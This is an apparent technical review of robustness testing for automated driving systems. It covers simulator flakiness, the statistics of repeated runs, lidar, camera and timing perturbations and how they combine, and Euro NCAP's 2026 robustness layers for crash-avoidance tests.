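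Osikowicz and colleagues compared repeated runs of 220 CARLA scenarios step by step. In 217 scenarios, the sensor data already differed between runs within the first three simulation steps, or 0.15 s. They attribute this mainly to the way the simulator sets up a scenario. Such differences can grow. In some runs of one scenario, another vehicle got ahead of the automated car before cutting in and caused a severe collision. In other runs, it cut in while still behind, and the automated car recovered from a milder collision.

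The simulator had in effect applied an unplanned perturbation. A flaky result can therefore mean that the simulator is unreliable, that the driving system is sensitive, or both. Replaying recorded inputs to one part of the software helps to tell these causes apart. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, recorded the messages between the modules of a driving system and replayed them to the planning module alone. The replays reproduced all 658 collision failures from the full simulations every time. If the original runs of such a system varied, the cause would then have to be something other than the planner's response to fixed inputs.

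Some researchers discard flaky tests, as the 2022 study of test selection did when building its data set. This is risky in sensitivity work because a test with a margin close to zero will often flip between passing and failing through ordinary noise, so discarding flaky tests removes many of the cases nearest the boundary. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one in which the simulation broke the laws of physics, when the streets disappeared from under the car. They recommend investigating the rest as possible failures of the driving system.

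### How many repeats are enough

If a setting fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, ten runs all pass with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This is 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. More runs lower the limit slowly:

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
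|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The *Safety integrity framework* instead uses a Bayesian estimate, (failures + 1)/(runs + 2), which gives 8 per cent for ten runs without a failure. This is a best estimate that assumes all failure rates were equally likely before testing, so it isn't comparable with the 26 per cent, which is an upper limit.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. This is enough to detect instability as severe as CARLA's in their study. Ten runs don't show that a particular scenario is stable, since one that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten.

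Repeating tests also changes how many failures a search finds. In the set-up with Pylot, Amini and colleagues found 19 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle when they ran each test once, and 66 when they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. Ten runs give a test ten chances to fail, so comparing two driving systems or search methods is fair only if both get the same number of runs per test.

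To show that a perturbation had an effect, the tester has to compare two sets of runs. Suppose the system passes all ten runs at the starting point and fails three of ten at the perturbed setting. If the perturbation made no difference, all three failures would still fall in the perturbed set by chance about 10 per cent of the time. With five failures, this would happen less than 2 per cent of the time. Small samples of passes and failures can therefore confirm only large effects.

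Margins need fewer runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the number needed at each of the two settings to detect a difference of δ is roughly

n = 16σ²/δ².

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With σ = 1 m, the tester needs about 16 runs per setting to detect a change of 1 m, and 64 to detect 0.5 m. A change of 2 m takes four by this formula, but about six in practice, because the tester has to estimate σ from the same few runs. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many runs per setting as detecting a simple difference of the same size, and needs four settings instead of two.

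For the smooth car on the dry road at night, the formula gives about 30 runs per setting to detect the 0.7 m lost to an extra 1 km/h. A step of 5 km/h removes 3.8 m, which a few runs will detect. Estimating a slope therefore takes fewer runs with a large step. The 15 m jump shows up in a few runs even with a small step, so the tester can use the remaining runs to look for a jump in small steps between the two ends of the large step.

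The formula assumes that the margins cluster around one average, so the tester should plot the individual runs before using it. Suppose ten identical runs give six margins near 4 m and four near −11 m. The average is −2 m, which is far from every run, and the standard deviation is almost 8 m, so the formula would require nearly 1,000 runs per setting to detect a change of 1 m. This spread comes from something the tester didn't control, such as the exact moment at which the camera took its images, rather than from ordinary noise. That factor switches the car between detecting the pedestrian in time and detecting the pedestrian 15 m later. The car's response is not robust to a perturbation too small to be recorded on the test sheet. The useful results are the share of runs in each group and the gap between the groups.

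Simplifying the scenario may help find the hidden cause. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* describes an automated way to remove the parts of a test that play no role in its failure. It uses repeated runs and a statistical comparison instead of a single pass or fail result. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. The method was tested on a lift dispatcher, a mobile robot and a robot arm, not on cars, but a driving scenario with fewer other vehicles would also have fewer sources of variation.

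Repeating a test won't reveal an error that the simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* cites several studies in which the same test gave different results in different simulators. If a jump appears in every run in one simulator and never in another, more runs in either won't show which simulator is right, so the tester needs a measurement from a real car.

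## Perturbing sensor data and timing, and following the effect to the vehicle

A tester can change the data that the car's software receives instead of changing the scene. A program can blur each camera image, delete lidar points or delay a command by an exact amount, and then repeat the same change, which is impossible with real rain. This section covers changes that weather, wear or a busy computer could cause. It leaves out deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the most harmful signal rather than a likely one. *SoK* (2025), a review of such attacks, points out that fooling one component doesn't guarantee harm at the level of the vehicle.

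### Component tests and closed-loop tests

The easiest test uses recorded sensor data. The tester runs a component, such as an object detector, on the original data and on an altered copy, then compares the outputs. Because the recording is fixed, a wrong output at one moment has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the system drives the car on the road or in a simulator, so each command affects where the car is when it takes the next image.

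Let sₜ be the state of the car and its surroundings at step t, and let δₜ be the perturbation. Then

aₜ = f(h(sₜ) + δₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ),

where h turns the scene into sensor data, f is the driving software, aₜ is its command and g describes how the car and everything around it move. A component test keeps every sₜ as recorded and examines only the first equation, often for only part of f.

The average steering error on recorded data can hide large differences in where the vehicle ends up. Suppose one perturbation turns the front wheels 1° too far left at every image, while another alternates between 1° too far left and 1° too far right. Both have the same average absolute error on recorded data. But if a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m drives 20 m at 20 km/h, taking 30 images a second and making no corrections, the first perturbation puts it 1.2 m off course and the second about a centimetre.

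A perturbation can also have less effect in a closed loop than in a recording, because the car can correct its course. If the first perturbation sends the car too far left, it may steer back and end up only slightly off centre.

### Image perturbations in two simulators

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) compared the two kinds of test for driver assistance. They found 38 kinds of image perturbation in the literature and kept 32. They excluded five that could make an image invalid or unrealistic, such as rotation, which can turn the road upside down. They also excluded zoom blur because it took 96 ms per image, which was too slow for the simulators.

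For the component test, they used SegFormer, a network that labels each pixel of an image as road, vehicle and so on. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area. For the closed-loop test, a network called DAVE-2 steered and controlled the speed on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. With five intensities, each perturbation had 50 runs per simulator. Some of the results were:

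| Perturbation | Segmentation score | Runs completed, Udacity | Runs completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Impulse noise was one of the two most harmful perturbations for segmentation but hardly affected the driving. Snow did little harm to segmentation, but with it the car failed 35 of 50 runs in the Udacity simulator. Zigzag lines made the steering in Udacity much less steady but caused no failures in 100 runs, although Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that all the perturbations expose failures.

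These results don't show how much of the difference comes from closing the loop, because the two tests used different networks for different tasks. The simulators also differ in how they move the car, and DAVE-2 was trained separately for each. It is safer to conclude that a ranking of perturbations for one system is weak evidence of the ranking for another.

### Altered sensor data on a real car

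Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco avoided this problem in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (July 2026) by testing the same software on recorded data and on the road. They ran two research systems, one at a time, on a Volkswagen Passat. The first was a network similar to DAVE-2 that turned camera images into steering commands. The second, Autoware Mini, grouped lidar points into objects and planned a path around them. They prepared 41 camera perturbations at five intensities and 31 lidar perturbations at three.

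They worked in three stages:

1. They applied every perturbation to a recording of a 128-second drive, with 3,840 images and 640 lidar scans.
2. They replayed recorded data on the car's own computers to find out which perturbations ran fast enough for live use. The limits were 33 ms per image and 200 ms per scan.
3. They altered the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with bends, parked cars and no lane markings.

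The second stage ruled out 5 camera and 11 lidar perturbations. One detailed snow model took about 36 seconds per scan, so the researchers added simpler versions of rain, snow and fog, in which a lidar point at distance d survives with probability e^(−αd). With α = 0.01 per metre, for example, 82 per cent of points survive at 20 m but only 37 per cent at 100 m.

On the road, at least 15 of the 36 remaining camera perturbations caused a failure at one or more intensities, as did 16 of the 20 lidar perturbations. The camera system's failures included wild steering at the start, too much or too little steering in bends, and collisions. The lidar system's failures were mostly collisions with obstacles. The car could handle every camera perturbation at one or more of the three intensities, but six lidar perturbations made it fail at all three.

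The table compares some lidar results. "Detections kept" is the average share of the original detections that remained when the researchers perturbed the recording:

| Lidar perturbation | Detections kept | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38% | Failed at two of three intensities |
| Random thinning, strong version | 74% | Passed |
| Fewer laser beams | 75% | Failed at two of three |
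| Impulse noise | 96% | Failed at all three |
| Thinning, mild version | 97% | Failed at two of three |
| Uniform noise on objects only | 97% | Failed at all three |
| Missing patches on objects | 97% | Passed |

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that strong degradation of the detector was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the vehicle to fail. The evidence that it wasn't necessary is good, because 12 of the 15 lidar perturbations that kept more than 80 per cent of detections still caused a failure.

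The evidence that strong degradation wasn't sufficient to cause a failure is weaker. Of the five perturbations that kept less than 80 per cent, four caused a failure, and only the strong version of random thinning did not. The researchers' other two examples kept 94 and 97 per cent, so neither shows strong degradation.

By this count, the failure rate was 80 per cent in both groups. When each intensity was counted separately, the rank correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the camera system, the correlation between steering error on the recording and failures was 0.56. Component tests therefore predicted failures to some extent, but not well enough to choose which perturbations to leave out of a road test.

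For example, a high-pass filter, which keeps only the fine detail in an image, produced an average squared steering error of 0.10 on the recording, compared with 2.66 for simulated snowflakes. At full intensity, the filter still led to a collision after 96 per cent of the route. Simulated raindrops produced a larger error than the filter, 0.80, but the car completed the route with them at full intensity.

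The researchers suggest that the timing of missed detections explains many of the lidar failures. In runs without a failure, the system detected at least 94 per cent of nearby vehicles on average. However, the system briefly lost vehicles and detected them again between scans, so the planner could not produce a stable path.

Average coverage doesn't show whether misses are consecutive or scattered. If a system misses a parked car in 6 of 100 scans, its coverage is 94 per cent in either case. At five scans a second, six consecutive misses last 1.2 s, during which the automated vehicle travels 6.7 m as if the road were clear. If the misses are scattered, the system loses the parked car and detects it again six times, and the planner may change the vehicle's path each time. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly by varying the timing of the misses while keeping their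 number constant.

The road results have other limits. There were 119 runs, about one per setting, so chance may explain some of the outcomes. The camera network had also learned to drive on the same street. The researchers tried a lower intensity only after a failure at a higher one, which assumes that milder changes are easier to handle. But smoke had its largest effect on the recording at the fourth of five intensities, so this assumption isn't always safe.

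Passing a simulated condition also doesn't mean that a car can handle the real one. The camera system failed all three runs with real raindrops, all three with mud on the windscreen, all three in sun glare and two of three on a wet road. These runs used a longer route than the runs with simulated raindrops, which may account for some of the difference.

### From a missing lidar point to a wrong prediction

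A change in lidar data too small to see can make a detector miss an object. In *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2025), Pham, Yang and Yang tested five lidar detectors, including one from Apollo, the automated driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. They applied 15 perturbations, one at a time, to 3,769 recorded scans. Most of the perturbation sizes came from lidar sensor specifications, which list distance errors of 2 to 10 cm in normal operation.

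The table shows how much the number of detected obstacles changed. In the first case, the researchers moved every point by up to 2 cm, using three random distributions. In the second, they removed 60 per cent of the points on each obstacle, roughly the effect of repainting it from white to black:

| Detector | Points moved by up to 2 cm | 60% of obstacle points removed |
|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 14 to 18% | 24% |
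| PointPillar | 6 to 10% | 21% |
| Apollo | 6 to 7% | 20% |
| VoxelRCNN | 5 to 6% | 15% |
| TED | 0 to 3% | 10% |

Removing one or two points changed the output of PointRCNN and the Apollo detector. The paper gives the number as two in its summary and one in its results. The number of detected obstacles changed by up to 2.5 per cent, and up to 12.5 per cent of obstacles shifted or changed size by more than 10 cm. Pham and colleagues found that these detectors add up confidence over all the points in a region and discard the region if the total is too low, so a single point can determine whether a region is kept. This is a threshold effect like the one in the invented detector. Ordinary variation is an unlikely explanation, because PointRCNN's results differed by at most seven obstacles between identical runs, while a 2.5 per cent change is more than 200 obstacles.

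The researchers then added position errors of the observed sizes to the input of software that predicts where other vehicles will go. The predicted paths shifted by less than 0.3 m on average, but in the worst 1 per cent of cases, losing a vehicle for one frame shifted its predicted path by as much as 9.8 m.

Intermittent errors distorted the predictions of Trajectron++, a widely used research predictor, more than constant ones did. In the worst 1 per cent of cases, an error of 0.34 m in every frame moved the final predicted position by 0.34 m, but the same error in every third frame moved it by 0.67 m. An error that appears suddenly looks like movement, whereas a constant error leaves a vehicle's apparent speed unchanged. For example, a sideways jump of 0.34 m between frames 0.1 s apart implies a speed of 3.4 m/s.

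This partly supports the explanation for the Passat's failures. Apollo's predictor often reacted more strongly to errors in every frame, though its predictions also fluctuated a lot without any perturbation. In simulation, the Apollo car sometimes stopped briefly for no reason, but its planned path stayed the same.

### Delay and dropped frames

Objects can also disappear if the computer can't process the sensor data in time, even when the data are perfect. *ADPerf*, a second study from 2025, by Pham, Costa and colleagues, measured this in Apollo and in Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. If new lidar scans arrive while either system is still processing an earlier one, the system keeps only the newest scan and drops any others that are waiting.

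On recorded drives, Apollo took an average of 116 ms to find obstacles in a lidar scan, compared with 8 ms for a camera image and 4 ms to merge the results. The lidar produced a scan every 50 ms, and Apollo dropped 53 per cent of the scans. Autoware took 128 ms per scan in simulation and dropped 7 per cent. These times come from one research computer, so they don't show how either system would perform on a production car's hardware.

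The time also depended on the scene. For Apollo, a straight-line fit gives

time per scan ≈ 101 ms + 0.79 ms × (number of detected obstacles),

or about 109 ms with 10 obstacles and 148 ms with 60. A crowded street therefore gives the car more to react to and less time to do it.

The researchers next altered recorded scans to slow the detectors. Adding obstacles increased the average processing time of CenterPoint, the detector used in Autoware, by 11.5 ms and raised the estimated share of dropped scans to 16 per cent. Trajectron++ still performed well despite the gaps, partly because no more than two scans in a row were missing.

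In the closed-loop simulation, Autoware had to drive 60 m and move into the next lane, which it did in 30 seconds. When the researchers added four vehicles to that lane, the car stopped and never moved again, even when it was safe to change lanes. Detection was as accurate as before, but the share of scans that took more than 100 ms rose from 14 to 23 per cent.

Pham and colleagues traced the problem through the software. When the tracker had not detected a vehicle for more than a second, it deleted the vehicle's history. If the vehicle was detected again, the tracker treated it as a new object, and without a history its predicted path was poor. The mismatch between prediction and detection made the planner start again, which took so much computing time that the car froze.

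This chain is convincing, but slow processing alone may not explain the first step. At ten scans a second, a vehicle has to be missing from ten scans in a row. If the system dropped 23 per cent of scans independently, it would drop all ten in only about one of every 2.4 million such sequences. The drops must have come in clusters or coincided with missed detections. The four extra vehicles also changed the traffic, so repeating the run with the same vehicles and a faster computer would be a useful control.

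Testers can also add delay directly. *SWIFT* (2026) reports closed-loop runs of a learned driving system in the CARLA simulator, where a perfect drive has a driving score of 100. With a delay of 500 ms between the camera images and the resulting command, the score was 50. With 1,000 ms it was 11, and the car succeeded in fewer than 1 per cent of 660 runs. The system made no new decision until the delayed command had taken effect, so at 1,000 ms it decided only once a second. The delay therefore made commands both older and less frequent, and the experiment can't show which mattered more.

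A constant delay is easier to test than the irregular delays of a busy computer. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) delayed the camera images of a simulated small-scale vehicle by up to 300 ms. It recommends comparing the delay a system can tolerate with the system's longest delays, not its median delay.

### Combining perturbations

The studies described so far mostly apply one perturbation at a time, but its effect also depends on the road. The Passat's camera failures clustered in five places. At one of them, in the middle of the route, five of the six categories of camera perturbation made the car steer too much. The car normally drove through there without trouble, so the failures required both the place and a perturbation. On a straight, empty road, many of the same perturbations might have seemed harmless.

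The Passat experiments can't show what happens when two sensors degrade together, because one system used only the camera and the other only the lidar. For detectors that use both, *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that accuracy fell further when fog, snow or motion blur affected both sensors than when it affected only one, and attributes this to the detector no longer having a clean sensor to rely on. The larger drop doesn't prove an interaction, because the two separate losses may simply add.

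Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, ran the comparison in a closed loop, testing learned driving systems in CARLA with faults in the camera, the lidar and both. Their own system, which estimates how reliable each part of the sensor data is, drove better than the alternatives in all three cases. Their fault generator picks one fault per sensor, so it can pair mud on the camera lens with missing lidar points, but it can't combine mud and darkness in the same camera image.

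A full factorial design can include such pairs. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used one to test how well five camera detectors recognised a stop sign in CARLA. It tested every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios. Fog and low light had the greatest effect. For one detector, YOLOv8, the predictions varied most when the fog was densest and the sun was below the horizon. They would also vary most there if the effects of fog and darkness were only additive, so this doesn't establish an interaction either.

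Vassilev and colleagues required the detectors to recognise the sign confidently by the time the car was 25.55 m away, its stopping distance on a dry road at 30 mph (48 km/h). They used the same distance in every scenario, so their tests in rain covered its effect on the camera but not on braking. Their formula gives a stopping distance of about 26 m on dry asphalt but 51 m on wet asphalt, for a reaction time of 1 s. A detector could therefore pass in rain even if it recognised the sign 25 m too late for the car to stop.

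*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* gives figures for a joint perturbation of UniAD, a network that goes from camera images to a planned path. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines motion blur with errors in the car's estimated position and heading. The planning error is the average distance from the path that the human driver took. The first row is not a published result but follows from the paper's percentages for how much of the damage a repair method undid:

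| Position and heading error, with blur | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | About 0.94 m | About 0.29% |
| 0.2 m, 0.5° | 1.62 m | 0.85% |
| 0.5 m, 1° | 1.85 m | 1.22% |
| 1 m, 2° | 1.68 m | 1.30% |
| 2 m, 5° | 2.30 m | 1.75% |
| 4 m, 10° | 4.05 m | 2.68% |

Even the mildest combination almost tripled the collision rate. Between the second and third intensities, the planning error fell while the collision rate rose, so a tester who recorded only the planning error would have thought the third was easier than the second. These figures can't show that blur and position errors interact, because that would also require results for each alone.

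Testing mild perturbations one at a time can be misleading. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tested driving models that build on vision-language models, which process both images and text. The planning error on recorded data was 0.39 m with clean images and in slight darkness, 0.40 m in moderate darkness and 0.91 m in severe darkness, where the collision rate also rose from 0.14 to 0.46 per cent. Moderate darkness alone therefore appeared to have almost no effect, but if a dirty lens dims the image further, the two together could have the effect of severe darkness.

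*GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports an even sharper change in one scene. One model scored 94 out of 100 with a clean image and 86 with a blur radius of 5, but at a radius of 6 its planned path left the drivable area. The researchers chose the scene because this model failed there and their own did not, so the example shows that such sharp changes occur but not how often.

The choice of measure can also hide a joint effect. *PriorEye* (2026) tests a planner that uses stored images of the area as well as its own cameras. The planner gave 97 per cent of its attention to a fallback memory under visual corruption, and 99 per cent under two corruptions combined. The share could hardly rise above 97 per cent, so the small increase doesn't mean that the combination did little extra harm.

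Sensor and timing perturbations deserve a joint test because there is a simple reason for them to interact. Take the earlier tracker that needs three detections in a row, and suppose that blur lowers the chance of detection in each image from 0.9 to 0.7. The tracker then needs an average of 6.4 images instead of 3.7. If the computer processes five images a second instead of ten, each of those images takes twice as long. At 60 km/h, the car travels this much further before it accepts the pedestrian:

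| Perturbation | Extra distance |
|---|---|
| Blur alone | 4.4 m |
| Slow processing alone | 6.2 m |
| Both | 15.1 m |

The separate effects add up to only 10.6 m. A component test of the detector would find the blur, and a timing test would find the slow computer, but neither would find the remaining 4.5 m. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) describes Bench2Drive-Robust, a closed-loop benchmark that covers camera failures, errors in the car's estimate of its own state, and control delay, so it includes the kinds of faults needed to test the combined effect.

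Testing every pair on a real car would take too long, because the 36 camera perturbations that ran fast enough on the Passat make 630 pairs, even with only one intensity each. A tester can start with perturbations that tend to occur together because they share a cause, such as low light and motion blur, or a crowded street and slow processing. For each pair, the tester picks intensities that the car can handle when each perturbation is applied alone, then runs a full factorial design in a closed loop, with several runs per setting.

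## Testing small variations on the track: Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Outside testers seldom have access to a car's sensor data, so they have to change the scene instead. Euro NCAP has done this in its new car ratings since January 2026. It makes small changes, which it calls robustness layers, to its standard track tests and checks whether the car still avoids the collision or slows as much as the manufacturer predicted. The tests cover only driver assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping.

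Palao, Schram and colleagues (2026) explain the change in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. Earlier tests used a few fixed values, so a manufacturer could tune a system to them. Euro NCAP's laboratories had also seen cars behave inconsistently when conditions differed slightly from those of a test.

### Standard range, extended range and layers

Each test scenario is now a grid. One axis is usually the car's speed, and the other is often the impact location, the point across the car's front where the collision would occur if the car did not react. Impact location runs from 0 per cent at the kerb side to 100 per cent at the opposite side. The standard range contains the basic combinations, and the extended range adds harder ones, such as higher speeds or a target that overlaps only the edge of the car. Robustness layers then change something else, such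 as how a pedestrian moves.

The grids contain many more cases than the old tests. For a car braking ahead, Euro NCAP used to run one pair of speeds at one impact location, with two following distances and two braking rates, which made four cases. It now defines eleven pairs of speeds and seven impact locations, which would make 77 cells if they all combine.

In the frontal collision and lane departure tests, about 80 per cent of the points come from the standard range, 10 per cent from the extended range and 10 per cent from the robustness layers. The low-speed tests have no robustness layers yet.

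### Predictions, random draws and the pass rule

Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the manufacturer predicts a colour for every cell before testing, either from simulations or simply as a claim. In a 60 km/h test against a stationary motorcycle, for example, green means no impact, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20, brown up to 30 and red anything faster. In the standard range, a green cell earns full marks and each step down loses a quarter of them.

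Euro NCAP then picks three to five standard cells and two extended cells at random in each scenario, leaving out those with a red prediction. It also picks one layer at random from those that the manufacturer has claimed and that Euro NCAP checks on the track. The laboratory runs the standard-range tests with that layer. If the car does worse than predicted, the layer fails for that scenario, and the laboratory repeats the test without the layer and leaves it out of the remaining runs. A layer that fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as pedestrians, fails in all scenarios with that kind.

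The layer score for a scenario is

available points × (layers claimed) / (layers that apply).

A car can earn these points only if it has at least 50 per cent of the standard-range points in that scenario, so that layers can't make up for a poor basic result. Suppose the standard range has eight cells and the car gets three green, two yellow, one brown and two red. It scores 4.75 out of 8, or 59 per cent, which is enough. With the approximate 80/10/10 split, no extended-range points and eight of ten layers, the car would score 47.5 + 0 + 8 = 55.5 out of 100.

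Ten layers apply to the test in which an adult walks out from the near side of the road:

| Layer | Change | Required result | How Euro NCAP checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person, not a robot, steers and controls speed for the last 4 s | Same colour or better | Track, if drawn |
| Pedestrian's speed | 3 km/h faster | Not red | Track, if drawn |
| Pedestrian's speed | 2 km/h slower | Same colour or better | Track, if drawn |
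| Starting point | 25% closer | Not red | Track, if drawn |
| Heading | Rotated by −10° or +20° | Same colour or better | Track, if drawn |
| Clutter | For example, a pole beside the path | Not red | Manufacturer's evidence, track on request |
| Headlamp glare | Stationary oncoming car at night | Not red | Manufacturer's evidence, track on request |
| Type of pedestrian, appearance, bad weather, low sun | Various | Function remains available | Manufacturer's evidence |

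(The two changes of speed belong to one layer, and the last row contains four layers.) The first four layers in the table test "decision and control", and the other six test "perception". The "not red" requirement seems to conflict with the general rule that any colour worse than predicted is a failure. If a cell predicted to be green turns yellow when the pedestrian walks faster, the car passes under the "not red" requirement but fails under the general rule.

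The draw has a fair chance of missing a weakness. Suppose a car can't cope with the closer starting point but its manufacturer claims all four track layers. The same four apply in six pedestrian scenarios: an adult from the near side, an adult from the far side and a child from behind parked cars, each by day and by night. If each layer is equally likely in every draw, the chance that the closer starting point never comes up is 0.75⁶, or 18 per cent. The chance that it comes up at least twice, and so fails for all pedestrian scenarios, is 47 per cent.

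### Keeping the rest of the test constant

A small change is informative only if everything else varies by much less. Driving robots and a satellite-guided dummy make this possible. In a valid run, the car's speed must be no more than 1 km/h above the target and never below it, and its path must stay within 5 cm of the intended line. The pedestrian's speed may vary by only 0.2 km/h, so the 3 km/h change is 15 times the tolerance. The car's speed tolerance matters more because, for the invented car on a dry road at night, a difference of 1 km/h at 60 km/h changes the margin by about 0.8 m, enough to turn a near miss into a light contact.

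Euro NCAP also allows a tolerance of 2 km/h on the impact speed because results vary between laboratories. For example, a car with a green prediction still passes if it touches the target at 1.9 km/h. If a car misses its predicted colour in a run without a robustness layer, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both.

The driver-input layer is deliberately less controlled. The test driver must drive in a relaxed way without watching the target, perhaps by looking at a phone, and may drift to a different impact location. The laboratory then compares the result with the nearest cell of the grid. This is realistic, but it changes the steering, the speed and the impact location together, so the laboratory can't tell from a failure which one caused it.

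### A pedestrian from the near side

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the dimensions for one version of this test. The pedestrian starts 4.0 m from the centreline of the car's path, normally moves at 5 km/h, and would be hit at 25 per cent of the car's width. One variation raises the pedestrian's speed to 8 km/h, and another moves the starting point 25 per cent closer, to 3.0 m.

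For a car 1.8 m wide, and a pedestrian who accelerates steadily over the first 1.0 m (1.5 m at the higher speed), the times are:

| Version | Time from first step to impact |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.3 s |
| 8 km/h | 2.3 s |
| Closer start | 2.6 s |
| Both (not in the programme) | 1.8 s |

The two changes together remove slightly less time than the sum of their separate effects, but the car still has little more than half the normal time.

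Walking speed also changes where the pedestrian is when the car must begin to react. From 40 km/h on a dry road, the invented car needs 13.4 m to react and stop, so it must begin to react 1.2 s before impact. At that moment, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is 1.2 m from the side of the car's path, but one walking at 8 km/h is 2.2 m away. Suppose the software avoids false alarms by waiting until a pedestrian is within 1.5 m of the path. The car then stops 2.2 m short of the slower pedestrian but hits the faster one at about 27 km/h, although its sensors work perfectly in both cases.

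With the closer start, the pedestrian reaches full speed only 1.1 s before impact instead of 1.8 s, and is still walking at about 3 km/h half a second before the car has to react. Software that assumes the pedestrian will keep walking that slowly may predict that they will arrive after the car has passed.

To add clutter, a laboratory can place a street-light pole 23 cm thick 2.5 m from the car's centreline and 1.0 to 1.5 m closer to the approaching car than the pedestrian's path. If the pedestrian appears 0.5 m wide and the camera is at the front of the car, the pole covers part of the pedestrian from about 1.9 to 1.4 s before impact. The view clears just before the hypothetical car has to react. If the pedestrian walks faster, at 8 km/h, the pole covers part of them from about 1.2 to 0.9 s before impact, around when the car has to react. A tracker that loses people behind poles could therefore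 pass the test with the pole and the test with the faster pedestrian but fail if the two were combined, which the programme does not test.

The headlamp test takes place at night under street lights. A stopped car with its low beams on faces the test car from the next lane, 1.5 to 2.5 m beyond the pedestrian's path, so the pedestrian walks in front of a bright background. This layer tests a combination of conditions because it adds glare to darkness. Any layer drawn for a night scenario also tests a combination, which is one advantage of applying layers to a grid that already includes difficult conditions.

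### An oncoming car and a drift across the line

Small changes in position can have a much larger effect in the lane-keeping tests. In one of them, a car drifts over the centre line towards an oncoming car, and its lane-keeping system has to steer it back. The distance between the cars when the first one crosses the line is

closing speed × (sideways distance left before a collision) / (sideways speed).

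At a closing speed of 140 km/h, or 38.9 m/s, and a sideways speed of 0.4 m/s, the bulletin gives:

| Oncoming car | Sideways distance left | Time left | Distance at line crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 0.82 m | 2.06 s | 80 m |
| 0.25 m further away | 1.08 m | 2.71 s | 105 m |
| 0.25 m closer | 0.58 m | 1.46 s | 57 m |

(One heading in Euro NCAP's bulletin gives the closing speed as 144 km/h, but the distances fit 140.)

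Each centimetre that the oncoming car moves sideways changes the distance by almost a metre. With a shift of 25 cm, which most drivers wouldn't notice, the system has to recognise the other car from 25 m further away or respond in 0.6 s less, depending on the direction of the shift. A system with a short detection range may struggle with the first change, and a slow one with the second, so a tester can't assume that either direction is harder.

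Palao and colleagues report that lane-keeping systems were generally stable under moderate variations, but moving the impact location caused the largest losses, especially with oncoming cars. They attribute this to the need to detect and classify the other car earlier and from further away. They write that Euro NCAP therefore limited the change so that less than 3 s would remain before impact when the car crossed the line. The July 2026 bulletin nevertheless includes a case with 3.41 s, at the slowest sideways speed of 0.3 m/s.

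### Where the pedestrian changes came from

The Swedish project VERDAS ("verification methods for robust driver assist system performance") proposed many of the pedestrian tests. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the crash data behind these tests. It concentrates on crashes in which a car and a pedestrian cross paths in straight lines, which make up 52 to 69 per cent of car-to-pedestrian crashes in German and Swedish data, and 63 to 82 per cent of the fatal ones.

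In their data, a pedestrian speed of 8 km/h looks less like a deviation than it does in the protocol. In 321 reconstructed German crashes with a pedestrian coming from the right, the average pedestrian speed at impact was 7.1 km/h, closer to 8 than to the standard 5. The standard deviation was large, at 4.6 km/h, so a minority of runners may have raised the average. At an ordinary crossing in Stockholm, by contrast, 90 per cent of pedestrians crossed at between 4.5 and 6.5 km/h. The faster test may therefore be more like real crashes than the standard test, which resembles everyday walking.

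The measurements also support varying the heading and starting position. At a crossing in Norway, many pedestrians stepped onto the road at an angle, well outside the painted lines. In Stockholm, people sped up just before they stepped out, unlike the dummy in most tests.

The choice of poles came from a closer study of individual crashes. Petersson and colleagues list 140 cases from six data sets. By their count, 124 involved poles, fences, bins or similar clutter, and 67 involved something that blocked the view. In 99 cases, several poles stood on the pedestrian's side. The test bulletin lists poles 23, 12 and 7 cm thick, which match the street lights, traffic lights and signs at these sites.

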